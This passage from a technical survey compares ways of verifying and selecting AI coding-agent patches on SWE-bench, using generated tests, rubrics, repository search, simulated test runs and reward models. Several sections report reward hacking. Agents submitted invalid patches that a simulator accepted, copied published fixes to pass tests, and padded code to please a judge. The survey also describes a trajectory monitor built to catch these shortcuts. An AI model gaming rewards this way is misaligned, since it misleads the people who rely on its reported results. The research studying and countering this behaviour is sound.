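| The ASCII class rejects a trailing newline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Neither |
| The Unicode class rejects a trailing newline | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Distinguishing |
| Both classes accept an ordinary username | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Neither |
| The ASCII class accepts a trailing newline | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Distinguishing and toxic |

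The last test comes from a misreading of the issue. The distinguishability rate is 50% and the toxicity rate is 25%. Every toxic test also counts as distinguishing, so a high distinguishability rate isn't necessarily good. Here the correct patches, A and C, still rank higher because they pass three tests while B and D pass two.

Jain and colleagues applied these measures to tests from their own agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Agentless, an earlier system that writes tests without exploring the repository. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests were distinguishing. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up to 10% of the tests on some problems.

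Many of the tests had a more basic fault. Some passed on the original code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Others failed even on the correct fix, mainly because the tests contained errors. Such tests often give every candidate the same result.

The 20% figure makes the tests look somewhat less useful than they are. A test that passes every correct patch and rejects 19 of 20 incorrect ones gets no credit under the formula. If two tests each let through a different incorrect patch, neither test is distinguishing, but a correct patch that passes both will have a higher total than either incorrect patch.

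### The hybrid rule

The hybrid verifier first keeps the n patches with the highest execution-free scores and removes the rest. It then adds the two scores for each remaining patch:

combined score = execution-free score + test score

Jain and colleagues apply the regression filter after the first cut. If they applied it before, the cut might remove all the patches with the best regression results, and every remaining patch would have a test score of zero.

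The execution-free score lies between 0 and 1, while test scores are whole numbers, so passing one more test outweighs almost any difference in the execution-free score. The execution-free score therefore matters only in the initial filtering and in breaking ties.

Suppose four new patches, W to Z, have the same regression results:

| Patch | Correct? | Execution-free score | Tests passed | Combined score, n = 3 | Combined score, n = 1 |
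|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | No | 0.95 | 6 | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| X | Yes | 0.80 | 8 | 8.80 | Removed |
| Y | No | 0.60 | 8 | 8.60 | Removed |
| Z | Yes | 0.30 | 7 | Removed | Removed |

The execution-free verifier alone would pick W, which is incorrect. The tests alone would leave X and Y tied. With n = 3, the hybrid rule picks X, because the tests eliminate W and the execution-free score breaks the tie. With n = 1, the first cut leaves only W, so the tests have no effect.

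A surface cue could still change the result with n = 3. If a confident summary raised Y's execution-free score from 0.60 to 0.85, Y would win with 8.85. The first cut can also eliminate every correct patch. If the verifier had scored X at 0.20, both correct patches would have ranked below W and Y, and with n = 2 neither would have been tested.

On the project page, Jain and colleagues describe the two stages in the opposite order, with tests eliminating patches before the execution-free verifier ranks the rest. In that order, a biased verifier could not discard a correct patch before its test results counted, but toxic tests would have more influence.

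### What each part contributed

Jain and colleagues compared several versions of the rule on the same 26 patches per problem. The last column converts the percentages into problems:

| Selection method | Best@26 | Correct picks out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution-free score only | 42.8% | 214 |
| Tests only | 43.7% | About 218 |
| Hybrid with regression tests only | 47.4% | 237 |
| Hybrid with Agentless tests | 48.8% | 244 |
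| Hybrid without the first cut | 49.8% | 249 |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% | 255 |

The full hybrid picked a correct patch on 41 more problems than the execution-free verifier did. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this gap. By the same rough calculation as for the R2E-Gym ablation, the gap would exceed two standard errors even if the two methods had different outcomes on 400 of the 500 problems. The hybrid still picked an incorrect patch on 67 of the 322 problems that had a correct one available.

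Regression tests alone accounted for 23 of the 41 extra problems. The generated tests might have produced some of this gain if Jain and colleagues had added them first. The benchmark may also favour regression tests, because its hidden tests include existing tests that must still pass, so a regression test could check part of the label directly.

The smaller differences are less certain. Replacing the Agentless tests with those from the trained agent solved 11 more problems, and adding the first cut solved another 6. A gap of 6 reaches two standard errors only if the two versions had different outcomes on at most 9 problems. Jain and colleagues suggest that the first cut helps by preventing toxic tests from promoting poor patches. This is plausible, but the gain could be due to chance.

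The version without the first cut uses the execution-free score almost entirely to break ties, yet it picked a correct patch on about 30 more problems than the tests alone. If the tests-only method broke ties arbitrarily, then ties were common and the execution-free verifier resolved many of them correctly, so its score must contain information about correctness. But in all these ties, the choice depended on a verifier that surface cues might mislead, with no further test result to correct a mistake.

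More tests should leave fewer patches tied. Increasing the number of patches from 16 to 21 raised the hybrid's success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%. The test-writing runs are also usually cheaper.

### Outvoting a biased score

The hybrid's success doesn't confirm that surface cues caused the execution-free verifier's mistakes. Two methods that fail on different problems can do better together even if neither is biased towards style. The abstract of Jain's later dissertation, *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (2026), describes inference-time verifiers as selecting for "textual plausibility", but the gain from adding tests is equally compatible with a verifier that misunderstands code for other reasons.

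If surface cues do cause some of the mistakes, tests could still reduce the damage considerably. In the earlier worked example, a cue put 5% of incorrect patches above every correct one, and the verifier picked correctly 42% of the time with 26 patches. Now add tests that every correct patch passes and that expose four out of five of the patches with the cue. Leave out the first cut, so that the score only breaks ties. Only 1% of incorrect patches can then displace a correct one. Since 65% of all patches are incorrect, the chance that none of the 26 does so is:

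(1 − 0.65 × 0.01)^26 = 0.9935^26 ≈ 84%

The success rate is nearly identical, because at least one of the 26 patches is almost certainly correct. With 100 patches, it falls to about 52%. The tests have made harmful cues rarer, but the verifier still scores patches with those cues higher.

This calculation optimistically assumes that the tests catch each misleading patch independently. The R2E-Gym coding and test-writing agents are both 32-billion-parameter Qwen models fine-tuned on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they may misinterpret the same issues in the same way. Misleading patches that result from these shared errors would then pass the tests.

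### Repeating the hybrid with other agents

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning on R2E-Gym problems. The agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt and 71.0% in at least one of 16 attempts. Hybrid selection solved 57.9% when choosing among 8 patches and 59.0% when choosing among 16. With 16 patches, it achieved about 58% of the improvement over a single attempt that perfect selection would have given, similar to the original hybrid's 55% with 26 patches. Together AI calls existing selection methods "far from optimal". Jain and Singh also trained DeepSWE's verifiers, so this was not an independent replication.

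*LatentSift*, by a separate group, repeated the procedure with 16 new runs per problem for each agent. It kept the half with the highest execution-free scores and then applied the tests. DeepSWE reached 59.26%, very close to the original result. The R2E-Gym agent reached 46.56%, compared with the 49.4% that Jain and colleagues reported for 16 patches. *LatentSift* used only one set of generated tests per problem, which may account for some of the difference.

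They also changed the execution-free verifier while keeping the patches and test results fixed. Replacing the R2E-Gym verifier with DeepSWE's raised the R2E-Gym agent's result from 46.56% to 49.70%, or about 16 problems. The choice of verifier mattered less for CWM, another open-weight agent, whose results ranged from 53.11% to 54.21% across the four verifiers they compared. Differences between execution-free verifiers can therefore still affect results when tests are also used, although these figures don't show whether surface cues cause those differences.

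The first cut rarely removed every correct patch. Among DeepSWE problems with at least one correct patch, the verifier kept a correct patch on 97.44%, compared with 93.19% when a random half of the patches was kept. If the new runs solved about as many problems as the original ones, the first cut lost roughly 9 problems, while the whole procedure missed about 59. In that case, most of the failures happened later, when a correct patch was still available but an incorrect one did better on the tests or won a tie. A stricter first cut would lose more problems because it would keep fewer patches.

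Run length, a very simple surface cue, did nearly as well as the trained verifier in the first cut. When the researchers kept the half of the runs with the fewest steps and left the later stages unchanged, DeepSWE scored 58.39%. The R2E-Gym agent scored 47.60%, a point more than with its own verifier. Run length therefore seems useful here, but earlier comparisons between different agents had linked longer runs to success on the same problem, so the direction of this cue may depend on whether one agent or several produced the patches.

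A good hybrid result is therefore weak evidence that the execution-free verifier can recognize correct code. A verifier that made the first cut mainly by run length could look almost as good, as long as the tests and the tie-breaking score were reliable at selecting among the remaining candidates.

Hybrid selection also uses many tokens. Checking 16 DeepSWE runs took about 1.04 million tokens per problem, more than the roughly 850,000 needed to generate them. Most of the checking tokens were for reading the trajectories. The *LatentSift* filter avoids this first reading by comparing the agent's internal states with states from earlier successful and failed runs. It reduced the total to about 392,000 tokens and reached 60.06%.

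### Better tests from newer models

Newer models write much better tests than those in the R2E-Gym study. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, measured how often a model could produce a test that failed on the original code and passed with the reference patch. Each model had one test-writing run per problem on SWE-bench Verified:

| Test writer | Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it |
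|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% |
| Codex-5.3 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B after training to write tests | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% |

A test can pass this check and still not distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. In the Django example, a test that covers only the ASCII usernames would fail on the original code and pass with the developers' fix, but Patch B would also pass it.

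Tao and colleagues used their tests to guide revisions, not to choose among patches. One agent writes a test without seeing any patch, and the system keeps that test unchanged once it has failed on the original code. A second agent then revises its patch until it passes the test, up to five times. In one Django example, the first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument was truthy, so it skipped the check for an empty list. The test used an empty list and failed, which led the agent to correct the condition.

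The effect of the tests depended heavily on which model wrote them. Without tests, the Qwen agent solved 61.2% of the problems. Its success rate fell to 57.3% with tests from the same untrained model and rose to 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote the tests and repaired the code, its success rate rose from 81.5% to 85.7%.

Poor tests are probably more dangerous in revision than in selection. An agent may damage a correct patch to satisfy a wrong test, whereas in selection, a test that every candidate fails doesn't change their ranking. Toxic tests that some incorrect patches pass can harm both revision and selection.

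Strong models can also write valid tests that check too little. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests raised its success rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while feedback from the hidden tests for the fix raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that SWE-bench Pro problems require broader test coverage. The median problem has three hidden tests for the requested change, compared with one on SWE-bench Verified. In a hybrid verifier, such gaps in coverage would leave correct and incorrect patches tied on the tests, and the choice between them would again depend on the execution-free score.

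Training can target this weakness. Tao and colleagues gave their test-writing model the full reward only if its test failed on the original code, passed with the reference patch, and correctly classified up to eight other patches. The gains varied by language. After training on Python alone, the model's tests failed before the fix and passed after it on 66.7% of Rust problems but only 2.4% of Java problems.

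Having separate agents write the patch and the test prevents the coding agent from adjusting the test to suit its patch, but both agents can still misread the issue in the same way, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. If both overlooked Django's Unicode class, Patch B would pass every generated test and tie with Patch A, and a confident account of the fix could still get Patch B chosen.

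## Does making the verifier inspect the repository help?

Inspecting the repository seems to help a verifier choose patches, but inspection accounts for only a small part of the reported gains. When Raghavendra and colleagues removed their verifier's access to the repository, Best@16 fell by 4.0 percentage points for one agent and 1.4 for another. When Zeng and colleagues removed repository search from theirs, AUC fell by 0.027. The largest improvements come from verifiers that also receive a known good fix or the text of the hidden tests, which nobody has for an unsolved issue.

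Neither group measured whether inspection makes a verifier less dependent on surface cues, because both left the comments, names and layout of the patches unchanged. The same is true of the papers that introduced three related methods.

### Why looking things up could reduce the bias

In the Django example, a verifier that reads only Patch B may miss that a second class needs the same fix, so a confident comment could influence its decision. If it opens the file, it will find the second class and won't need to rely on the comment.

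Inspecting the repository helps only if the verifier uses what it finds. A model that is free to search can still answer from its first impression, so researchers have tried checklists, questions that must be answered with file names and line numbers, and templates that require a trace of each test. Searching also exposes the verifier to text in the repository that can mislead it, such as function names and old comments. The verifier still has to read the patch too, and any comments the agent put there can also mislead it.

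### A checklist written from the code

The method that Raghavendra and colleagues propose, Agentic Rubrics, adds a repository search to rubric grading:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It has up to 30 turns to search and read files.
2. It writes the weighted criteria, grouped on four axes. "File change" covers where and how much the patch edits, "spec alignment" covers the requirements in the issue, "integrity" covers cheating and side effects such as weakened tests, and "runtime" covers how the program should behave.
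3. GPT-5 receives the issue, one patch and the rubric, and marks the criteria. The patch with the highest weighted score wins.

The model that searches the repository never receives the patches, so their style can't influence the criteria it writes. GPT-5 receives neither the repository nor the agent's trajectory.

Here is an invented rubric for the Django issue that uses all four axes. Patches A and C are both correct, but C blocks the newline in a different way from the developers' fix:

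| Axis | Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File change | Replaces `$` with `\Z` in the ASCII class | 2 | Met | Met | Not met |
| File change | Replaces `$` with `\Z` in the Unicode class | 2 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Spec alignment | Both classes reject a trailing newline | 3 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Integrity | Leaves the existing tests unchanged | 2 | Met | Met | Met |
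| Runtime | Ordinary usernames still pass | 2 | Met | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | 11 | 11/11 = 1.00 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 7/11 = 0.64 |

The repository search produced the Unicode class criterion, which exposes Patch B. It also produced two criteria that require one particular fix, and Patch C lost four points on them. If both of those criteria had a weight of 3, B and C would tie at 7/13, or 0.54.

A surface cue could still affect the marking. If Patch B contained a comment saying that both classes now reject newlines, GPT-5 might mark the third criterion as met, because it can't open the file to check. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the marking for consistency and found that GPT-5 gave the same mark in all five repeats for 98 of 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. That result doesn't rule out the problem, because a comment could mislead GPT-5 in the same way every time.

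### What repository access adds

Raghavendra and colleagues compared rubrics with five other ways of picking one of 16 patches on SWE-bench Verified:

| Selection method | Repository access | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | No | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Overlap with the other patches | No | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 judge | No | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Generated tests | Yes | 33.6% | 49.0% |
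| Similarity to another agent's fix | Yes | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Agentic Rubrics | Yes | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | – | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics did best with both agents, beating the GPT-5 judge by about 18 problems with one and 20 with the other. By the rough calculation used for the R2E-Gym ablation, a gap of 20 is at least two standard errors if the two methods had different outcomes on at most 100 problems. The advantage is therefore likely to be real, but not certain.

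Repository access doesn't guarantee a better choice, though. The generated tests and the comparison with another agent's fix both relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploring the repository, and both did slightly worse than GPT-5 reading the patch alone.

The rubric method also uses a second strong model, so comparing it with the GPT-5 judge can't isolate the value of searching the repository. To isolate it, Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rubrics from the issue alone. Scores fell by 4.0 points to 36.6% for Qwen3-32B and by 1.4 points to 52.8% for Qwen3-Coder. On patches from Qwen3-32B, the weaker agent, the rubrics beat the GPT-5 judge only when Sonnet could read the code. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, the rubrics kept most of their advantage without the search, and the 1.4-point difference is only seven problems, which could be chance.

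The rubrics became more specific when they were written with access to the repository. For an issue in a parser, the rubric written without the repository required the patch to target "code paths handling relational operators", while the one written with it required a new `visit_Compare` method in a named class. The second is much easier to mark, but a correct patch that handles comparisons elsewhere would fail it.

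The results depend heavily on which model explores the repository. On the Qwen3-Coder patches, rubrics from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all led to a Best@16 of about 54%. Rubrics from Qwen3-32B led to only about 43%, well below the 50.2% that GPT-5 achieved with no rubric. Formatting problems explain some of the shortfall, because Qwen3-32B produced a usable rubric for only 74.6% of the issues, and without one every patch scores zero. But if the choice between patches was effectively random on the other 25.4%, and those issues were of ordinary difficulty, Best@16 with usable rubrics was still only about 44%, so a poor rubric can evidently be worse than none.

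Writing a rubric and marking 16 patches cost about 29 cents per issue, while generating and running tests cost about 52 cents.

### Criteria that penalise harmless differences

Across all patches from Qwen3-32B, rubric scores had an AUC of 0.886. Patches that passed the hidden tests mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, and failed ones often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. As with other pooled AUCs, some of this separation may come from recognising easy issues.

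The disagreements with the tests are more informative. One involves a matplotlib inset plot that crashed when a user saved the figure with tight margins. The patch returned a dummy box of zero size, which stopped the crash and passed the hidden tests. The rubric required the inset to keep its correct size and position, which the dummy box doesn't ensure. This is a good reason to mark the patch down, and finding it took some knowledge of what the code is for.

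But in the audit where GPT-5 found 54% of such objections substantive, it put the other 46% in low-utility categories. These include criteria that demand one implementation when several would work ("Over-Specified Fix"), purely cosmetic complaints ("Style Nit"), and criteria that the developers' own fix violates. Raghavendra and colleagues' instructions may encourage some of this, since they tell the exploring model to study the repository's coding style and to reward minimal changes.

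Criteria on the file change axis are the most likely to penalise harmless differences. In one Django issue, a property named `ordered` wrongly reported that certain grouped query results had a defined order. A file change criterion limited the fix to that property, between lines 1218 and 1230 of one file. A spec alignment criterion in the same rubric required the property to stay true when the user had explicitly asked for an order. A patch that made the fix in another function could fail the first criterion without changing anything a user would notice, while failing the second would mean a real bug, yet the final score adds the two criteria together.

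The developers' own fixes all pass the hidden tests, yet they averaged only 0.82 on rubrics from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Raghavendra and colleagues report that scores were otherwise high, with the file change axis a recurring exception.

Such criteria might still improve selection. Failed patches also lost points for unnecessary edits, so the size and location of an edit carry some information about correctness. But both can change without affecting what the program does, so they are surface cues by the definition used here. A verifier can raise its Best@16 partly by scoring a surface cue more systematically. This is one reason the better results for rubrics don't establish that rubrics reduce the bias.

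### Questions about a known fix

Dockerless, the verifier that Zeng and colleagues built, searches the repository for each issue but starts from a reference patch:

1. A model reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions. They may concern where the fix belongs, what the code should do, which tests would confirm it, and what else might break.
2. For each question, a separate sub-agent searches the repository with read-only commands such as `find` and `grep`. It returns an answer with the relevant files and line numbers.
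3. The model reads the issue, both patches, the questions and the answers, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The probabilities of 1 and 0 give the final score in the same way as those of YES and NO.

A single model with nine billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B, does all three jobs. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples from a larger model, GLM-5, using only those in which GLM-5's verdict agreed with the test results.

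They compared Dockerless with eight other verifiers on two samples that each contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect patches:

| Verifier | Kind | AUC, SWE-bench Verified | AUC, Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | Trained, searches the repository | 0.810 | 0.721 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted judge | 0.759 | 0.595 |
| GLM-5 | Prompted judge | 0.732 | 0.625 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Prompted judge | 0.707 | 0.639 |
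| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted judge | 0.694 | 0.585 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | Trained scorer | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| R2E-Gym Verifier | Trained scorer | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| SWE-Gym Verifier | Trained scorer | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| OpenHands Critic | Trained scorer | 0.486 | 0.522 |

The four prompted judges also saw the reference patch, according to the prompt in the appendix. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether the trained scorers did. They learned to evaluate trajectories or patches without a reference, so they probably had less information than Dockerless.

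The comparison with the prompted judges has a different weakness, which is that the judges gave only 0 or 1 while Dockerless gave a continuous score. If Zeng and colleagues computed AUC directly from the judges' 0s and 1s, each pair of a correct and an incorrect patch with the same score counted as a tie, or half a win. Continuous scores from the same judges might have brought their AUC closer to 0.810.

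### How much comes from the search?

Zeng and colleagues also ran Dockerless with different numbers of questions on the SWE-bench Verified sample. With no questions, and therefore no search, the AUC was 0.783. It was 0.810 with four questions, 0.796 with six and 0.803 with eight.

The lead over the best trained scorer was 0.143 with the search and would have been 0.116 without it, so most of the lead must come from something else, such as the reference patch or the training. The 0.027 that the search added is uncertain. With 250 correct and 250 incorrect patches, the standard error of an AUC near 0.8 is about 0.02, although comparing two settings on the same patches is more precise. The 0.027 may also overstate the benefit of searching, because the model had learned to judge patches with answers provided and may have done worse without them simply because the input was unfamiliar.

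The search may add so little partly because the sub-agents never see the patch under review. Their prompts contain only the issue, the reference patch and a question, so they can't follow up anything peculiar to that patch. In the case of the agent that added a `validate` method the program never calls, Dockerless would find the mistake only if a question about the reference patch happened to lead to the loading code. One advantage of this design is that the candidate's comments and layout can't influence the search.

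Zeng and colleagues' only evidence on surface form is the matplotlib patch that the DeepSWE Verifier scored at 0.035. Dockerless scored it at 0.996, after its sub-agents found that the fix had to apply to both the horizontal and the vertical axis. This is encouraging, but it is a single case that Zeng and colleagues chose, and the DeepSWE Verifier had neither the reference patch nor the search results.

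The need for a reference patch limits where Dockerless is useful, but it suits training, where developers' fixes are already available. In training, it worked well as a substitute for tests. Starting from an agent that solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, reinforcement learning reached 62.0% with Dockerless as the reward and 62.4% with real tests, while the DeepSWE Verifier produced no improvement. These are differences of two to nine problems, but the order was the same on two other benchmarks.

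An unsolved issue has no reference fix, so someone would have to supply a substitute. The obvious one is a fix by a strong agent. Raghavendra and colleagues tried this in their similarity method, which did worse than a judge with no reference. That method only compared two patches and didn't gather evidence from the repository for each candidate, so a version of Dockerless that used an agent's fix might do better. But if the agent's fix were wrong, the questions would also be about the wrong thing.

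### Tracing the code without running it

In another approach, the verifier works out what each test would do. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave models two patches for the same issue and asked whether both would produce the same test results. The models could search the repository, read the tests, and run small separate scripts to check how Python behaves, but they couldn't run the project's code.

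In the standard version, the model reasoned without a set format, while in the "semi-formal" version it had to fill in a template with what each patch changes, what each test does under each patch and why, and the conclusion that follows. To conclude that the patches differ, the model had to name a test that would pass with one and fail with the other.

One example is a pair of Django patches for formatting two-digit years. The first called `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and the second used `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. Both seem to produce "76" for the year 476, and the standard version, relying on what the name `format` usually means, declared them equivalent. With the template, the model searched the patched file for the definition of `format` and found that Django's own function of that name replaces Python's there. Django's function expects a date, so the first patch crashes.

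Ugare and Chandra's set of 170 patch pairs comes closer than anything else in this work to testing surface resemblance, because it includes patches that look alike but have different test results. With Claude Opus 4.5, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, mostly by helping the model recognize equivalent patches. It did little to help the model detect real differences between look-alikes. The published percentages fit a split of 100 equivalent pairs and 70 look-alikes with different results. With that split, correct answers rose from 78 to 93 on the equivalent pairs, but only from 55 to 58 on the look-alikes.

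They also took 200 patches from a coding agent, half of them correct, and had models compare each one with the reference patch:

| What the model did | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the issue and patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One answer, with the full text of the edited files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Searched the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Searched the repository and filled in the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

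Searching without the template gave Claude Opus 4.5 no advantage over reading the edited files. The template added 6 points, or 12 patches, but it nearly doubled the number of steps, from about 20 to 38, so the benefit may come from searching longer as much as from the format. The results still support the idea that a verifier has to be made to look for evidence, because only allowing it to search changed little.

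For comparison, a standard text-matching routine was right on 73% of the same patches. This figure slightly overstates its accuracy because Ugare and Chandra chose the cut-off that worked best on those patches.

In some of the remaining errors, the verifier seems to fall back on surface cues. When the source code of an outside library was unavailable, Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a function did from its name. In other cases, it didn't trace the code far enough, or noticed a real difference but dismissed it. In a related test with questions about code, a model gave a long but wrong argument. It traced five functions carefully but missed later code that already handled the problem it had found.

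The 93.0% result comes from a verifier that had the reference patch and could read the tests that normally stay hidden, so its task was to predict the outcome of known tests. Predicting what an unknown test suite should require is harder, so the result isn't an estimate of how well the method would choose a fix for a new issue.

### Simulated test runs

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate a test run. The model receives the patch, the relevant code and the text of the tests, reasons about what would happen, and writes a report of which tests pass, followed by a verdict of 1 or 0. To choose among patches, the researchers ran the simulation three times on each and averaged the verdicts.

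With eight runs per issue on SWE-bench Verified, this raised an agent's success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. The R2E-Gym verifier reached 59.4% on the same runs and stopped improving after about five runs. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of simulation with a stronger agent and raised its success rate from 61.4% to 70.8%. A perfect choice among the runs would have given 76.2%.

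Sun and colleagues suggest that the simulation does better because long trajectories contain noise that makes the older scorers less accurate. But their simulator also receives the reference patch and the text of the hidden tests, neither of which the R2E-Gym verifier was built to use. The 8.8-point gap therefore can't be credited to simulation alone, and the method as they describe it can't choose a patch for an unsolved issue. Song and colleagues list the test cases among the inputs but don't mention the reference patch.

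Even when the model can see the tests, its simulation makes many mistakes. Sun and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter version agreed with real test runs 75.4% of the time, and their 72-billion-parameter version 77.0%. GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model not trained for the task, was right 76.8% of the time. Song and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.6% in their text, but their table lists that figure as precision and 71.6% as accuracy.

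Sun and colleagues trained two versions of the model on about 4,000 examples each, one that reasoned through the tests before giving its report and one that didn't. Reasoning raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. The written reasoning may not faithfully trace the program, though, since a larger model wrote the training examples after seeing the real test results.

The difference was even clearer when the simulator supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. With the version that didn't reason, the agent's runs became drastically shorter after about 20 training steps because the agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the simulator accepted. Sun and colleagues don't identify which feature of those patches led the simulator to accept them, so it's unclear whether it was a surface cue. With the version that reasoned, training remained stable and the agent's success rate on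 the real tests rose from 52.0% to 55.0%.

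## Can training make a verifier judge the code, and would the usual scores show it?

Training can make a verifier better at telling correct patches from incorrect ones, but the usual scores can't show whether it does this by judging the code. Best@K, accuracy, AUC and calibration error all compare the verifier's answers with test results, so a verifier that relies on surface cues can do well on all of them if those cues predict the results. The measures can also disagree, so a verifier that is good at choosing patches may still be harmful as a training reward.

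### Equal at choosing patches, unequal as rewards

Shum and colleagues found such a verifier while developing SWE-RM. They compared two early versions, A and B, which raised an agent's success rate by nearly the same amount when choosing among its patches (4.7 percentage points for A and 4.5 for B). They then used each as the reward in reinforcement learning. The agent improved steadily with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

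The verifiers did differ on two other measures. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and B's calibration error was about three times A's. Best@K didn't show the difference because it depends only on the top-scoring patch for each issue, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every run.

In Shum and colleagues' setup, the agent attempts each problem 16 times, and the training method compares each run's reward with the rest of the group:

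advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative advantage less likely. Here is an invented example with four runs on one issue and two verifiers, M and N:

| Run | Correct? | Score from M | Advantage with M | Score from N | Advantage with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.18 |
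| Q | Yes | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.2 | −1.57 |
| R | No | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.7 | +0.39 |
| S | No | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.6 | 0.00 |

Both verifiers would submit P, so Best@4 can't distinguish them. But N discourages Q, which is correct, more strongly than it encourages P, and it also encourages R, which is incorrect.

AUC detects this kind of error when it compares runs on the same issue. M ranks the correct run above the incorrect one in all four pairs, while N does so in only two. However, Shum and colleagues' AUC pools runs from different issues, so a verifier can also raise it by recognising easy issues, which gives the agent nothing useful to learn from.

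### Does poor calibration explain the collapse?

Shum and colleagues argue that calibration matters too. They conclude from a short derivation that training on calibrated scores gives the same average update as training on the true labels.

Perfectly calibrated scores can still be useless for training. Suppose an agent solves an issue in 80% of its runs and the verifier gives every run a score of 0.8. The scores match the success rate, but they are identical for successful and failed runs, so the agent learns nothing from them. Training on the true labels would have reinforced the successful runs.

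Poor calibration can also be harmless. If the score is the only reward, halving every score could make the calibration error much worse without affecting training, because the differences from the average and the standard deviation both halve and the advantages stay the same. Uneven distortions, such as very high scores for a few incorrect runs, would do more damage.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of calibration, because A and B also differed in their training data. Both had 20,000 trajectories, but A's came from several agents and several problem collections, with two successes for every failure. B's came only from Claude Sonnet 4 and one collection, with four failures for every success. Any of these differences could have contributed to the collapse.

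A smaller conflict between measures appears in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen Team compared evaluators that inspect and test whole generated repositories. With up to four candidates per task, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best one on 67.3% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 54.5%. But when the evaluators filtered out poor candidates, the ones DeepSeek kept had a slightly higher average test score (0.611, compared with 0.595 for Qwen). That difference may be chance, since each evaluator kept fewer than 130 candidates, but Qwen showed no advantage in filtering even though it was clearly better at picking the best candidate.

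### When the agent outgrows the verifier

The verifier usually stays fixed while the agent is trained with reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team argue that no fixed reward stays effective as the agent improves, because the agent learns to exploit whatever the reward doesn't measure. They recommend updating the verifier throughout training.

Their most relevant evidence comes from agents that build web pages. When the judge saw only source code and fixed screenshots, the agent learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its score. When the judge operated the page in a browser, the reward was more useful and code length stayed stable. Extra styling code can change how a page looks, so length isn't purely a surface cue here, but the first judge still rewarded it more than it deserved.

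The team saw a similar problem on repository issues, even though the reward came from tests. Agents passed the tests through shortcuts that avoided the intended work, such as looking up the published fix. A copied fix is correct, so the copying can be detected only from the trajectory. The team then added a monitor that read each trajectory and penalised suspicious steps, and they updated it as new shortcuts appeared. Across three benchmarks, this reduced the share of attempts that passed with a shortcut from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

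These results don't show that every fixed reward must fail. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested what happens when a test suite consistently accepts particular wrong programs. Random errors in a reward tend to average out over training, but a suite like this keeps rewarding the same wrong programs. Even so, the reward that went to wrong programs didn't grow over 400 training steps. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger agent or longer training might give a different result.

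None of these experiments trained an agent against an execution-free verifier of repository patches. Training against Verifier B comes closer, but Shum and colleagues don't identify what the agent learned to do before training collapsed, so surface cues are only one possible explanation for the collapse.

### What more varied training data achieves

For SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 trajectories and kept about 100,000 after removing unusable ones. They varied the training data in several ways to find out what makes a good verifier.

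Adding training data had a large effect at first. A verifier trained on 500 trajectories had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 trajectories, giving the verifier more candidate patches could make the result worse. Verifiers got better at choosing among patches up to about 25,000 trajectories and changed little after that.

The ratio of successful to failed runs mostly affected calibration. The table gives results for two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max:

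| Successes to failures | Successes in training data | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best@32, Flash | Best@32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
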